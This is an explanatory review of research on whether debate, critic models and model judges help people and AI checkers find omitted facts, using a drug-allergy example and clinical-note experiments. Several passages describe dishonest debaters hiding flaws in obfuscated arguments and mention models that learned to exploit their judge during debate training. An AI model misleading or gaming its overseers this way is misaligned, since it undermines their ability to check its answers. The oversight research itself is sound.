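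Accuracy can also hide an opponent's success in finding the omitted fact. If the opponent mentioned the allergy every time and the doctor ignored it half the time, accuracy would be the same as if the opponent mentioned it half the time and the doctor always listened. The first problem calls for better presentation, and the second for a better search.

To test whether an opponent helps by exposing omitted defeaters, researchers could put one decisive fact into the source material, then count how often the opponent states it and how often the judge changes their answer when it does. Among these experiments, Michael and colleagues' count of unused evidence comes closest to this test, but it covers only the sessions that went wrong. The results for people are therefore evidence that an opponent improves decisions, but only indirect evidence that it does so by exposing omitted defeaters.

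### When the model is usually right

Consultancy experiments usually make the consultant wrong half the time, which is far worse than most people would accept from a model they rely on. Rahman and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of what happens at other error rates. If a consultant is right with probability *c* and people respond as they did in the experiment, their accuracy is

83.9% × *c* + 37.4% × (1 − *c*)

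This equals the 70.1% for debate when *c* is about 0.7. If the model were right more often than that, people would make fewer mistakes overall by listening to it alone.

Readers would make different mistakes with a debate than with a single consultant, though. If 25 of 100 recommendations were wrong, readers with a single consultant would accept about 16 of the wrong ones and reject about 12 of the right ones. With a debate, they would accept 7 or 8 of the wrong ones but reject about 22 of the right ones. The debate would still be worth having for an antibiotic that could kill the patient. The estimate depends on two assumptions, neither of which is likely to hold exactly: that people would treat a reliable consultant the same as an unreliable one, and that debate works equally well whichever side is right.

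Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested a case of this kind. They told 192 people that a model was usually but not always correct, and gave them difficult questions on which GPT-4 was known to be right 75% of the time. Everyone could talk to the model before giving a final answer. Half first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. These arguments resemble the two-sided explanations in the previous section more than a true debate.

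Seeing arguments for both answers made people more accurate when the model was wrong, but gave no overall advantage. If the model is wrong on a quarter of the questions, a 12-point improvement on those adds only 3 points to overall accuracy, and a 4-point loss on the rest would cancel it. An opposing argument is most useful when the model's own argument misleads people, which happens less often with better models. Reporting only overall accuracy may therefore hide the most important benefit.

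In a second study by the same team, online research did not replace an opponent. People who researched the model's answers online became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. This happened whether or not they had the model's guidance on what to look for.

### Critics

A reader may not need a full debate. Critique models just point out what is wrong with an answer. Saunders and colleagues in 2022, and the OpenAI team that built CriticGPT in 2024, found that such critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code written by models, though the critics sometimes reported problems that did not exist. Some flaws in summaries and code are omissions, such as a missing check on what the user types in. However, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) summarises both results without separating omissions from false statements, and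 help with flaws in general does not establish that critique models detect what is missing.

Developers often train a model by having a second model judge its answers and rewarding the ones the judge accepts. If the judge accepts a wrong answer, the training teaches the model to produce more like it. In their own experiment, Elasky and colleagues tested whether a critic makes the judge's verdicts more accurate. One model, the proposer, solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle and argued for its solution. A critic then agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The critic could accept a sound answer, unlike a debater who has to oppose whatever the other side defends.

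The researchers scored the judges using macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well a judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones. Compared with hearing the proposer alone, adding the critic raised the score by between 7 and 16 points in three of five pairings of models and made no measurable difference in the other two. In the three pairings that improved, the judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before.

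The critic helped in the pairings where it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims. In the two failures, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judges did much less checking once they had a critic's response, treating its disagreement as testimony to summarise. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that, with only five pairings, these conditions are a plausible hypothesis rather than a rule.

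The judges could see the whole problem and the whole solution, so the critic had no hidden information to reveal. It could, however, add something like an input on which the program fails. Such an input is a rebutting defeater for the claim that the program works, and finding it takes reasoning rather than access to extra information. The proposer and critic in each pairing were also the same model, and the critic sometimes caught what the proposer had missed. This partly answers the worry that a second copy of a model would miss whatever the first one missed.

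Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. Removing the later rounds, in which proposer and critic replied to each other, made no measurable difference. This suggests that one independent objection may help a reader nearly as much as a debate and take less work to produce, at least when the judge can check the objection directly. The replies may matter more when an objection needs answering. For instance, if the critic cites an old allergy entry, the proposer should have a chance to cite the later test that showed the entry was wrong.

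Carro and colleagues also found that debate does not reliably help a model judge. When the judges had no instructions about what to believe beforehand, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but cut the much smaller Gemma-3-4B's from 72% to 48%. The researchers suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and that most of these models probably knew the facts already. They also cite two 2026 studies of training by debate. In one, debate training reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how it is rewarded. In the other, models became more accurate at mathematics but also learned to exploit the judge.

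### Flaws that nobody can locate

An opponent may know that an argument is wrong without knowing where. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated-arguments problem. In their debates about physics questions, a dishonest debater could make an argument with many steps, one of which contained a fatal error that neither side could find.

They use prime numbers to illustrate the problem. A computer can quickly establish that a very large number is not prime, but finding its factors may be practically impossible. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that such a number is prime and divides the claim into parts: it has no factor in this range, none in the next range, and so on. The opponent knows that at least one part must be false but cannot say which. If only one of 1,000 parts is false and a judge checks 20 at random, there is a 98% chance that all 20 will be correct.

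The dishonest debater doesn't need to know where the error is either. In Barnes and Christiano's method, the debater keeps adding claims that are probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. If the answer is wrong, ten independent claims of this kind will include at least one false claim about 99.9% of the time. The debater can then use that claim to support the answer without knowing which claim is false.

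The judge can't distrust every long argument whose opponent says "there must be a mistake somewhere", because a dishonest opponent can say the same about a sound argument. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate may be trustworthy only for arguments that are short enough to search for mistakes, or robust enough to hold despite a few errors.

### Letting the opponent be unsure

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes rules under which the opponent can win without finding the flaw. A prover argues for an answer, and the opponent, called the estimator, only states probabilities.

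1. The prover gives an answer, and the estimator states its own probability for the claim in question.
2. The prover breaks the claim into smaller claims that together settle it.
3. The estimator assigns probabilities to the smaller claims.
4. The prover picks one whose probability it considers wrong, and has to say whether it is too high or too low.
5. They break that claim down in the same way, and continue until they reach a claim that a person can judge directly.

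The prover's reward increases with the size of the error it exposes, and it loses if it gets the direction of the error wrong. The rules also include a check on whether the estimator's probabilities for the smaller claims are consistent with its probability for the larger claim.

Suppose the prover offers ten smaller claims, one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator can give each a 10% chance of being false. Whichever claim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimator is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover does the same thing in the next round, the error shrinks to about 1 point. The prover therefore gains very little from an obfuscated argument.

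However, an estimator can spread the same doubt over a sound argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can still win if it can answer all of the smaller claims correctly and the argument is stable. They call an argument ρ-stable if its conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong whenever each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong.

In their example, two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. The majority disappears only if a quarter of those studies are wrong. If that quarter is chosen at random, each favourable study has a 25% chance of being wrong and the conclusion is certain to fail, so ρ is 4. An argument with ten steps that all have to hold is more fragile. If one step chosen at random is wrong, each step has a 10% chance of being wrong and the conclusion is again certain to fail, so ρ is 10.

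The rules err on the side of rejection, so the estimator can defeat an unstable argument when it is false but may also defeat it when it is true. The guarantee against dishonest provers holds only on average over many questions, and the estimator may need far more computation than the prover. The bound in the proof includes a factor of 2 to the power 3 × *q*, where *q* is the number of smaller claims per round. When *q* is 10, that factor is more than a billion. Three of the researchers found an error in the main theorem of an earlier version of the paper and corrected it by changing the definition of stability. The result concerns what training would reward in theory, and the paper leaves experiments with language models to future work.

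These rules are of limited use against a single omitted defeater. An opponent who has seen the allergy can simply state it. If the opponent hasn't, the prover has to defend the claim that nothing in the patient's chart rules out the drug, which is false if even one entry does. Repeatedly halving a chart of 200 entries takes about eight rounds, with ρ equal to 2 in each. The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows as ρ raised to the number of rounds, here 2⁸ or 256, so debate is no more efficient than checking the 200 entries one by one.

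## Experiments on model judges that look for omissions

A doctor has no time to check 200 chart entries against every recommendation, but a language model can do it cheaply. Many developers already use model judges, which are language models that check text from other models. The judge usually receives the source and the text and is asked to report whatever is wrong. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, judges working this way caught false statements far more reliably than omissions. They caught more omissions when they first listed the facts in the source and then looked for each one in the text, but they still missed most of them.

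### Lines missing from a copy

In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested a very simple version of the task. They gave 14 models an original document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines deleted, and asked which lines were missing. The 4,302 documents were poems, sequences of numbers and pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code). Every deleted line counted, so the models did not have to decide what was important.

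A model could name every missing line just by repeating the whole original, so the researchers used the F1 score, which is high only if a model lists most of the missing lines and few others. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best with an average of 71.2%, followed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 69.6%, both in reasoning mode. GPT-4o scored 42.0%, and no model scored above 40.0% on pull requests. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do much better.

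For comparison, the researchers inserted lines about Harry Potter into documents instead of deleting lines. Three models found nearly all the lines inserted into poems, with F1 scores of about 99.5%. On missing lines, the same three scored between 30% and 74%. The choice of lines may explain part of this difference, since a model can notice Harry Potter in a poem without comparing the two versions.

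Fu and colleagues suspect that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on other parts of a text as it processes each part. Every piece of text has a "key", which helps determine how much the model draws on it. A deleted line has no key in the copy, so the model has nothing there to attend to. When the researchers put a marker in each gap, scores rose by 35.7% on average. This fits their explanation but does not prove it, because the markers also revealed where the gaps were and how many lines were missing, which would have helped a person too. Fox and colleagues point out that a real checker cannot use such markers, because whoever inserted them would already have to know where the gaps were.

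The models also tended to do worse when fewer lines were missing, at least with poems and numbers. That is a bad sign for checking justifications, where a single missing fact may be the one that matters. Reasoning mode added 7.6 points to Gemini's average and 2.7 to Claude's. It used about 8,000 extra tokens (words or parts of words) per document, more than the original and the copy combined.

### Removing facts from clinical notes

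Fox and colleagues used clinical notes to test whether model judges notice when an important fact is missing. The notes are drafted by an AI scribe that listens to a consultation, and they should record the important facts in different words and leave out the small talk. Like a justification, such a note is not a copy of its source, so a checker cannot simply compare lines. Fox and colleagues work for Composo, a company that makes evaluation tools, and have published their prompts and data.

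They first needed notes with nothing missing, and notes by clinicians turned out to be unsuitable. They audited 98 of them against transcripts of role-played consultations, and every one had at least one material discrepancy. The average was 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in another. So they made their own test notes in five steps:

1. A model reads the transcript, without seeing any note, and lists the facts that a note should contain. Three further model calls audit the list.
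2. A model corrects the clinician's note against the transcript and the list. The result is the intact note.
3. A model finds every place where the intact note states a particular fact.
4. The researchers' software produces a twin of the note with that fact removed.
5. Models from different companies check that the fact has gone and that the note still reads naturally.

The last step rejected 55 of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact, mostly because a trace remained or the note no longer read naturally. About a third of the facts appeared more than once in the intact notes. The researchers therefore also made notes that kept a fragment of the removed statement or a full restatement elsewhere.

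The final test had 293 notes with a missing fact, 202 with a false addition or alteration, and 112 intact notes. Of the 293 missing facts, 150 were completely absent, 86 remained as fragments, and 57 remained as restatements. Two models had graded 151 of the missing facts as critical, meaning their omission could change treatment or create a safety risk. One of these critical facts was an allergy to the antibiotic clindamycin.

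### Comparing two notes and flagging one

Fox and colleagues scored judges in two ways. In the paired test, a judge scores a flawed note and its intact twin separately. It earns a point if it gives the flawed note the lower score and half a point for a tie, so guessing earns 0.5 on average. In real use, the judge sees one note without its intact twin and has to decide whether to flag it, so the relevant measures are its detection rate and false-alarm rate.

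The eight basic designs combined three two-way choices. The judge checked either faithfulness alone (whether the transcript supports what the note contains) or both faithfulness and completeness. It gave either a yes-or-no verdict or a score from 0 to 10, either once or eight times. All eight designs used the same GPT-family model without reasoning, to match what developers can usually afford.

| What the judge checks | Answer | Times asked | Paired score, commissions | Paired score, omissions | Omissions detected | False alarms |
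|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Yes/no | 1 | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Faithfulness | Yes/no | 8 | 0.904 | 0.509 | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Faithfulness | Score | 1 | 0.911 | 0.549 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Faithfulness | Score | 8 | 0.944 | 0.582 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Both | Yes/no | 1 | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Both | Yes/no | 8 | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Both | Score | 1 | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
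| Both | Score | 8 | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

Every design did much better on commissions (0.79 to 0.94) than on omissions (0.50 to 0.63). Most of the failures on omissions were ties. In the design that scored both qualities once, the two notes tied in 63% of pairs and were in the right order in 27%. Counting each tie as half gives 0.27 + 0.63/2 = 0.585.

None of the eight designs was of practical use on single notes. The last design in the table flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the intact ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Two designs detected about 40% of omissions, but they also flagged nearly a third of the intact notes. Even the best design scored only 0.68 in the paired test when the missing fact was critical.

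### Exceptions to the pattern

Most of the other judges in the study showed the same weakness. Composo's own production judge scored 0.518 on omissions and 0.886 on commissions. The researchers also wrote a prompt specifically to find omissions, with eight worked examples. It scored 0.639 on omissions and 0.754 on commissions.

Fox and colleagues also ran two of the eight designs on a Gemini model. The model was again much better at detecting commissions than omissions, but one design had some practical value, flagging about 20% of the notes with omissions and between 0.9% and 3.6% of the intact ones. None of the eight designs did this well with the GPT-family model. However, the Gemini model could not run without reasoning, so the improvement may have come from the reasoning or from the model.

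One judge followed the general method of RAGAS, an open-source library for evaluating models, by listing about 62 facts from the transcript and checking each against the note. Its measure of how many facts the note covered reversed the pattern, scoring 0.817 on omissions and only 0.665 on commissions. The judge was useless in its basic form because it flagged any note that did not cover the full list, including 98.7% of the intact notes. But its paired score suggested that a judge can detect omissions if it works through a list of facts.

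### Changes that did not help enough

The first remedies Fox and colleagues tested were the three choices in the table. Asking about completeness and asking for a score instead of a verdict each raised the paired score on omissions by about 0.05 on average. Asking eight times raised it by about 0.04.

The researchers then changed the wording of Composo's production judge, which had an instruction that omissions were not errors. Deleting that instruction lowered the detection rate from 16.4% to 13.1%, while adding an instruction to report omissions raised it to 25.6%. The added instruction helped, since the false-alarm rate was 12.1% in all three versions. But the paired score was still only 0.556, and the false-alarm rate was above the 10% that the researchers had set as the most a user could tolerate.

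GEPA is a program that repeatedly has a model rewrite a prompt and keeps the versions that score best. One prompt it produced scored 5.2 points higher than the original in the paired test on the 20 consultations used to select it, but 2.3 points lower on 47 new ones.

Rewording a judge's prompt can make it catch more flawed texts simply by making it flag more texts overall. The researchers showed this with a separate set of medical texts in which physicians had marked false statements. Adding completeness to the prompt raised the share of flawed texts that the judge flagged from 87.8% to 96.8%, but it also raised the share of sound texts flagged from 52.8% to 72.9%. The judge was no better at distinguishing flawed texts from sound ones.

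Fox and colleagues conclude that the question "is anything missing?" gives a judge nothing to check. The judge can compare a false statement with the transcript, but an omission leaves no statement to compare.

### Listing the facts first

Their remedy is to replace that question with many smaller ones, such as "does the note mention the clindamycin allergy?" The pipeline they built works as follows:

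1. A model lists the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note, about 39 on average.
2. Another call removes unsupported or duplicate facts and grades the rest as critical, supporting or peripheral.
3. The judge checks the note for each fact and reports whether it is fully present, partly present or absent. A further call rechecks the facts it reported as absent.
4. The software flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

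The second successful method puts the same procedure into one prompt. GEPA produced this prompt in an early run, when the judge had no reasoning mode and so no room to write out a list. The prompt did badly then but worked once the researchers switched on reasoning. The judge scores each note out of 10, and the method flags a note if at least two of three runs score it below 10.

| | Pipeline | Single prompt |
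|---|---|---|
| Omissions detected | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Critical omissions detected | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| False alarms | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Reported cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |
| What a flag contains | The missing fact, its grade and a supporting quotation | A score below 10 |

The single prompt detects more omissions, but its flag leaves the doctor to find out what is missing, while the pipeline identifies the missing information. According to Fox and colleagues, physicians in the earlier study of AI-drafted replies to patients caught about a quarter to a third of planted omissions. Both methods catch roughly the same share, though the texts and errors were different.

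The final rule in the pipeline strongly affects how many omissions it detects. If the software averaged the results for all 38 or so facts, one missing fact would lower the average by less than three percentage points, a change that small differences between notes could easily hide. On the 47 new consultations, averaging detected 7.6% of omissions at a false-alarm rate of 2.1%. The rule about critical facts, applied to the same results, detected 20.6% at the same false-alarm rate.

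The list alone accounts for only part of the improvement. When the researchers gave an ordinary judge the pipeline's list but still asked for one overall score, its paired score rose from 0.570 to 0.634. This judge gave only four different scores across 198 notes. A simpler version of the pipeline, which required a separate answer for each fact on a similar list, scored 0.786.

The pipeline has an unfair advantage because it looks for omissions in much the same way as the researchers created them, starting from a model's list of the facts in a transcript. Fox and colleagues reply that their RAGAS-style judge, which used different prompts, did about as well as the simpler pipeline in the paired test. They also gave a physician ten notes on which the pipeline and the best ordinary judge disagreed, and the physician agreed with the pipeline every time. The physician was a co-author but was not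 told which judge had given which verdict. This evidence makes it unlikely that the result depends on particular prompts. But the researchers acknowledge that no independent clinician has confirmed that leaving a listed fact out of a note is a real fault.

Looking for missing facts also does little to catch invented ones, since adding a false statement doesn't remove a true one. The pipeline's coverage score was only 0.661 on commissions, compared with 0.978 for the single prompt, so users of the pipeline would need a separate check for false statements.

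### What reasoning adds

A judge that checks 38 facts separately also does more computation than one that gives a single answer. To find out whether this explained the improvement, Fox and colleagues gave several single-call judges more room to reason and left their prompts unchanged. These are the paired scores on omissions from the 47 new consultations:

| Judge | No reasoning | High reasoning |
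|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 0.570 | 0.670 |
| Ordinary prompt with the list of facts | 0.634 | 0.699 |
| Hand-written prompt about omissions | 0.635 | 0.649 |
| GEPA's list-and-check prompt | 0.546 | 0.669 |
| Simpler pipeline | 0.786 | not tested |

Reasoning helped, but no single-call judge caught up with the pipeline. It also improved detection of commissions, so judges remained worse at finding omissions.

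With reasoning on, the ordinary prompt did as well as GEPA's prompt in the paired test. GEPA's prompt was useful on single notes because it gave nearly all the intact ones exactly 10, so flagging anything below 10 was a workable rule. The researchers did not test whether the ordinary prompt would do the same with reasoning on. The Gemini result suggests that it might. If so, developers could get much of the benefit just by switching reasoning on.

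### Facts that appear somewhere else

Both methods fail when the note still states the removed fact elsewhere. The pipeline flagged none of these 57 notes. The single prompt flagged four (7.0%), hardly more than its false-alarm rate, while it flagged 53.3% of the notes that no longer stated the fact anywhere.

In 55 of the 61 cases that Fox and colleagues built, the surviving statement was not under the expected heading, so someone who looked only there would miss it. This is their answer to the possible objection that nothing is missing from such a note and the judge is right not to flag it.

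In a justification, the equivalent is a model that mentions the allergy when summarising the patient's history, then recommends the antibiotic without referring back to the allergy. The allergy is not strictly an omitted defeater, because the text states it. But the recommendation does not take it into account, and a hurried doctor may not either. This justification would pass a check that only looks for a mention of the allergy.

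### Notes from working products

Fox and colleagues also tried both methods on notes from three commercial scribes, which they had already examined for a separate census. They used 87 notes with an omission confirmed by their reviewers and 174 with no confirmed errors. With the original rules, the pipeline detected 51.7% of the notes with omissions and gave false alarms on 22.4% of the others. The single prompt detected 85.1% and gave false alarms on 44.2%.

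The real notes were less complete than the artificial ones, so the judges flagged more omissions throughout. Some of the false alarms may have been real omissions that the reviewers missed. With a stricter threshold, the single prompt detected 32.2% with 5.2% false alarms, close to its original performance. But anyone using the method would need their own set of checked notes to find the right threshold.

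The pipeline's explanations were more accurate. They identified the confirmed missing fact in 34 of the 45 notes it correctly flagged, according to an automatic comparison of the wording.

### What a flag is worth

A doctor who sees a flag wants to know how likely it is to be right, which depends on how common omissions are as well as on how the judge performs. Suppose 200 of 1,000 texts have an omission and a judge performs as it did on the artificial notes.

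| | Best of the eight designs | Single prompt | Pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts with an omission that it flags | 17 | 74 | 49 |
| Texts without one that it flags | 52 | 50 | 22 |
| Chance that a flag is right | 24% | 60% | 69% |
| Texts with an omission that it doesn't flag | 183 | 126 | 151 |
| Chance of an omission if there is no flag | 20% | 14% | 16% |

A flag from the single prompt raises the chance of an omission from 20% to 60%, so it is worth acting on, but the absence of a flag lowers the chance only to 14%. A flag from the pipeline is a little more likely to be right, but an omission is also more likely when the pipeline raises no flag than when the single prompt raises none. With the best of the eight ordinary designs, the presence or absence of a flag should barely change the doctor's estimate.

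If only 5% of texts had an omission, a flag from the single prompt would be right 24% of the time. The false-alarm rates are also uncertain, because the single prompt wrongly flagged only seven of the 112 intact notes and the pipeline only three. The 95% interval for the single prompt's false-alarm rate runs from 3.1% to 12.3%, so if 20% of texts had an omission, its flags could be right anywhere from 43% to 75% of the time. The difference between the single prompt's 60% and the pipeline's 69% is therefore not firmly established.

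In the earlier silence example, a perfect comparison with the writer's material cut the risk of an omitted defeater from 12% to 2.4%. A judge with the same rates as the single prompt would cut it only to about 9%, assuming that the defeaters the writer missed were outside that material.

### Planted errors in answer keys

Judges may fail on clinical notes because the notes are complicated and the judges cannot tell which facts are important. Chen and colleagues, who proved that a reviewer cannot certify completeness, also ran experiments in which the importance of facts played no part.

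One experiment used 240 answer keys, each meant to list every word with a particular meaning according to WordNet, a database of English words. A model reviewed three versions of each key: the original, one with two wrong words added, and one with two correct words removed. The model had to name any words that should be removed from the key or added to it.

| Reviewer | Wrong words caught | Missing words recovered | Unneeded additions per original key |
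|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.6% | 10.0% | 1.10 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 86.0% | 14.8% | 1.18 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 86.0% | 37.5% | 5.46 |

The largest model recovered more missing words, but it seems to have done so partly by guessing more, since it also proposed more than five additions to keys that needed none.

The database also lacks some synonyms, so some of those additions may have been correct. Chen and colleagues therefore ran a second test in which the correct answers were not open to dispute. They gave GPT-5.1 a list of 15 words, a rule such as "contains a double letter" and a key that was supposed to list every word that fits the rule. GPT-5.1 could find any missing word by checking each word on the list against the rule. It caught 94% of the wrong words planted in the keys and 64% of the missing words, but it also proposed additions to 54% of the keys that were already complete.

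Chen and colleagues subtract this 54% from the 64%, which leaves a difference that could be chance, so an addition from this reviewer is poor evidence that a key is incomplete. But the subtraction understates the reviewer's ability to find the missing word, because proposing any word is much easier than naming the right one. A person or a program with a list of 15 candidates could quickly test each proposal and keep the correct ones, though checking them would be harder with only a meaning and no list.

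### Where reasoning closed the gap

The same researchers tested how well models write complete answer keys. On the 15-word lists with reasoning off, GPT-5.1 had an F1 score of 0.93 when judging single words, but 0.67 when it had to write out all the words that fitted. Turning reasoning on raised its score to 0.98 on both tasks. It also raised Claude Opus 4.8's score for writing the list from 0.88 to 0.96, slightly below its score for judging single words.

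Their explanation is that reasoning lets the model apply the rule to each word in turn. Fox and colleagues made their judges do essentially the same thing with facts. This method works well when there is a complete list to check and a clear rule for each item.

Writing software tests offers neither, because the model must infer from a description how a program should behave. On this task, reasoning narrowed the gap for Opus from 0.27 to 0.10 but did not help GPT-5.1. These results are about writing sets, and Chen and colleagues did not test whether reasoning also helps a model review a set someone else wrote.

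### From clinical notes to justifications

Fox and Chen and their colleagues did not test justifications, but their results suggest that a checker might look for an omitted allergy by listing the facts in the patient's chart and determining whether the recommendation deals with each one. Unlike a note, which is supposed to record everything important, a sound recommendation can leave out most of the chart, so the checker has to find the few missing facts that would change the decision.

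The grading step in the pipeline comes close to doing this. Under its written standard, a fact is critical if a competent doctor might act differently because the note left it out, as with a missing drug allergy. This standard resembles the test for a harmful omission in a justification, but it also covers facts that support the recommendation. When Fox and colleagues extended the rule to merely supporting facts, detection rose to 59.0% but false alarms reached 35.7%. False alarms would probably be even more common with justifications, which leave out far more.

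The grades are open to dispute. Two models that graded the same details without a written standard agreed barely more often than chance. With the standard, they agreed fairly well. But the physician author at first confirmed that only one of ten facts the pipeline had called critical was critical, then raised this to six after considering more of the context. All ten were clinically relevant, but the pipeline had exaggerated their importance. Doctors will learn to ignore a tool that does this too often.

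The pipeline also grades each fact before anyone looks at the note, so the note's wording cannot influence the grades. A checker of justifications could not fully follow this order, because it needs the recommendation to recognise rebutting defeaters and the stated reasons to recognise undercutting ones. It could instead list the facts first and see the recommendation and its reasons only when grading starts. If it grades facts one at a time, it could still miss weak defeaters that matter only in combination.

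The method also depends on having a source that contains the defeater. Without one, the checker has to think of possible defeaters and check whether any are true.

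## Trials of structured searches for defeaters

If none of the documents the model received mentions the patient's allergy, a checker first has to think of the possibility. "The patient may be allergic" is only a candidate defeater. It becomes a defeater if the patient turns out to be allergic. The doctor might find this out by asking the patient or phoning the other hospital. She then has to weigh the allergy, because a mild rash thirty years ago counts for less than a collapse last spring.

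A search can go wrong at any of these steps. Everyone may overlook allergies, the other hospital may give a wrong answer, or the doctor may misjudge how serious the reaction was. Most trials have tested only whether a model can come up with candidate defeaters.

### Critical questions

The philosopher Douglas Walton, with Chris Reed and Fabrizio Macagno, catalogued common patterns of argument, which they called argumentation schemes. Each scheme comes with critical questions about the ways in which arguments of that pattern tend to fail. The antibiotic recommendation follows the pattern known as practical inference: we want to cure the infection, this drug would cure it, so we should give the drug. In simplified form, its questions are these:

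| Critical question | What it might bring up |
|---|---|
| Does the action conflict with another goal? | The patient is pregnant and the drug could harm the baby |
| Is there a better way to reach the goal? | A safer drug would work as well |
| Is the action possible? | The patient cannot swallow tablets |
| Would it have bad side effects? | The patient is allergic |

The laboratory report calls for different questions, because here the argument relies on someone else's testimony. Is the laboratory competent to run this test? What exactly did it report? Do other results agree? What evidence is the report based on? The last question could reveal that the sample tube was mislabelled.

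Asking about side effects is much more helpful than asking "is anything missing?", but someone still has to think of allergies and then get an answer from the patient or another hospital.

In *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026) asked nine models critical questions about the models' own moral arguments. They used 200 dilemmas in which neither option is clearly right.

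1. The model under test reads a dilemma, reasons about it, and gives a verdict with a justification.
2. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identifies the scheme that the argument follows and rewords its critical questions to fit the dilemma.
3. The model under test answers the questions.
4. Two judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, score the answers. They consider whether the claims are reasonable to believe, whether they bear on the conclusion, and whether they give enough reason for it.

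The judges found a failure on at least one criterion in 18% of the defences they scored. The rate was 1% for GPT-5.4 and 55% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most failures concerned whether the answers gave enough reason for the conclusion.

These figures measure how well a model can defend an argument, not whether the argument left anything out. The questions in step 2 cannot introduce facts that the dilemma doesn't mention. If the dilemma were the antibiotic case with the patient's allergy left out of the description, the model could be asked about side effects and correctly reply that nothing in the description suggests any. It would score well even though its argument missed the allergy.

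The scoring may penalise a good response to a real defeater. Weak defences were about as long as strong ones but used words such as "might" and "could" more often, roughly 13 times per 1,000 words against 9 in the rest. Henselmans and colleagues conclude that models mostly lost marks by qualifying their claims under questioning, and they acknowledge that the scores don't show whether a qualification was justified. A model that raised the possibility of an allergy when questioned, and withdrew its recommendation until somebody had checked, could lose marks for doing what the doctor needs.

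The questions also depend on which argument the model presents. The researchers could compare reasoning with justification for eight models, and in each, the justification used a different scheme from the reasoning on at least 20% of the dilemmas. Someone who questions only the justification may therefore miss questions that the original reasoning would have prompted. Asking a fixed set of questions about the conclusion, whatever reasons the model gives, would partly guard against this.

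### Assurance cases and eliminative argumentation

Engineers have long faced a version of the same problem, because no one can list everything that might go wrong with a new machine. For systems such as aircraft and cars, they often write an assurance case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. The argument divides a main claim, such as "the system is acceptably safe", into smaller claims until each one rests on evidence, such as a test result.

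Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0*, describe the traditional assurance case as a positive argument, which people accept if they judge its evidence, assumptions and reasoning to be good. They worry that human judgment is prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that supports one's existing view. The antibiotic recommendation is a very small argument of this type, with three reasons in favour and none against.

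In eliminative argumentation, engineers add to the diagram whatever might defeat each claim, piece of evidence and step of reasoning, and then try to rule it out. For example, the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN, has a system for dumping the beam before it can damage the machine. The engineers claim that one part of this system will signal another to dump the beam within 100 microseconds. They list four defeaters for this claim: the connection is damaged, the transmission is too slow, the power fails, or the warning from the detectors arrives late.

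Engineers call these doubts defeaters as soon as they write them down, before anyone knows whether they are true. Most of them are therefore only candidates in the sense used above. The notation separates undermining defeaters, which attack a piece of evidence, from undercutting defeaters, which attack a step of reasoning. An engineer would probably classify the mislabelled sample tube as undermining.

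It is less clear how much confidence a case gains when engineers rule out a defeater. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes the "calculus of confidence" as a research topic. It says that a newly identified defeater adds doubt, and that a good answer to it restores confidence to about its earlier level. Yet eliminative argumentation is supposed to increase confidence as engineers rule out defeaters.

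Both descriptions can be right, depending on how confident the reader is at the start. Suppose the antibiotic could be unsuitable for ten independent reasons, each with a 5% chance of being true. A doctor who allows for all of them should put the chance that none of the ten applies at 0.95¹⁰, or 60%. Ruling out one raises this to 63%, and ruling out all ten raises it to 100%. A doctor who had never considered them might start near 100% and end there too, but with much better grounds. The fault-tree experiments suggest that many people start too high because they hardly allow for dangers that nobody has named.

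The number of defeaters ruled out is therefore a poor measure of confidence. Ruling out a defeater that had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being true barely raises confidence, and a writer could include hundreds of such defeaters in a case.

### Trials with GPT-4

The main trials of using language models to find defeaters date from 2023 and 2024. The models tested are now several generations old, so the percentages are mostly of historical interest, but researchers still find it hard to decide what counts as success.

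Shahandashti, Belle and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases*, asked GPT-4 Turbo 22 questions about the notation of eliminative argumentation. Two experts rated the answers from 1 (totally correct) to 5 (incorrect), averaging 1.40. The ratings showed that the model knew the notation, but none of the questions required it to search a real assurance case for defeaters.

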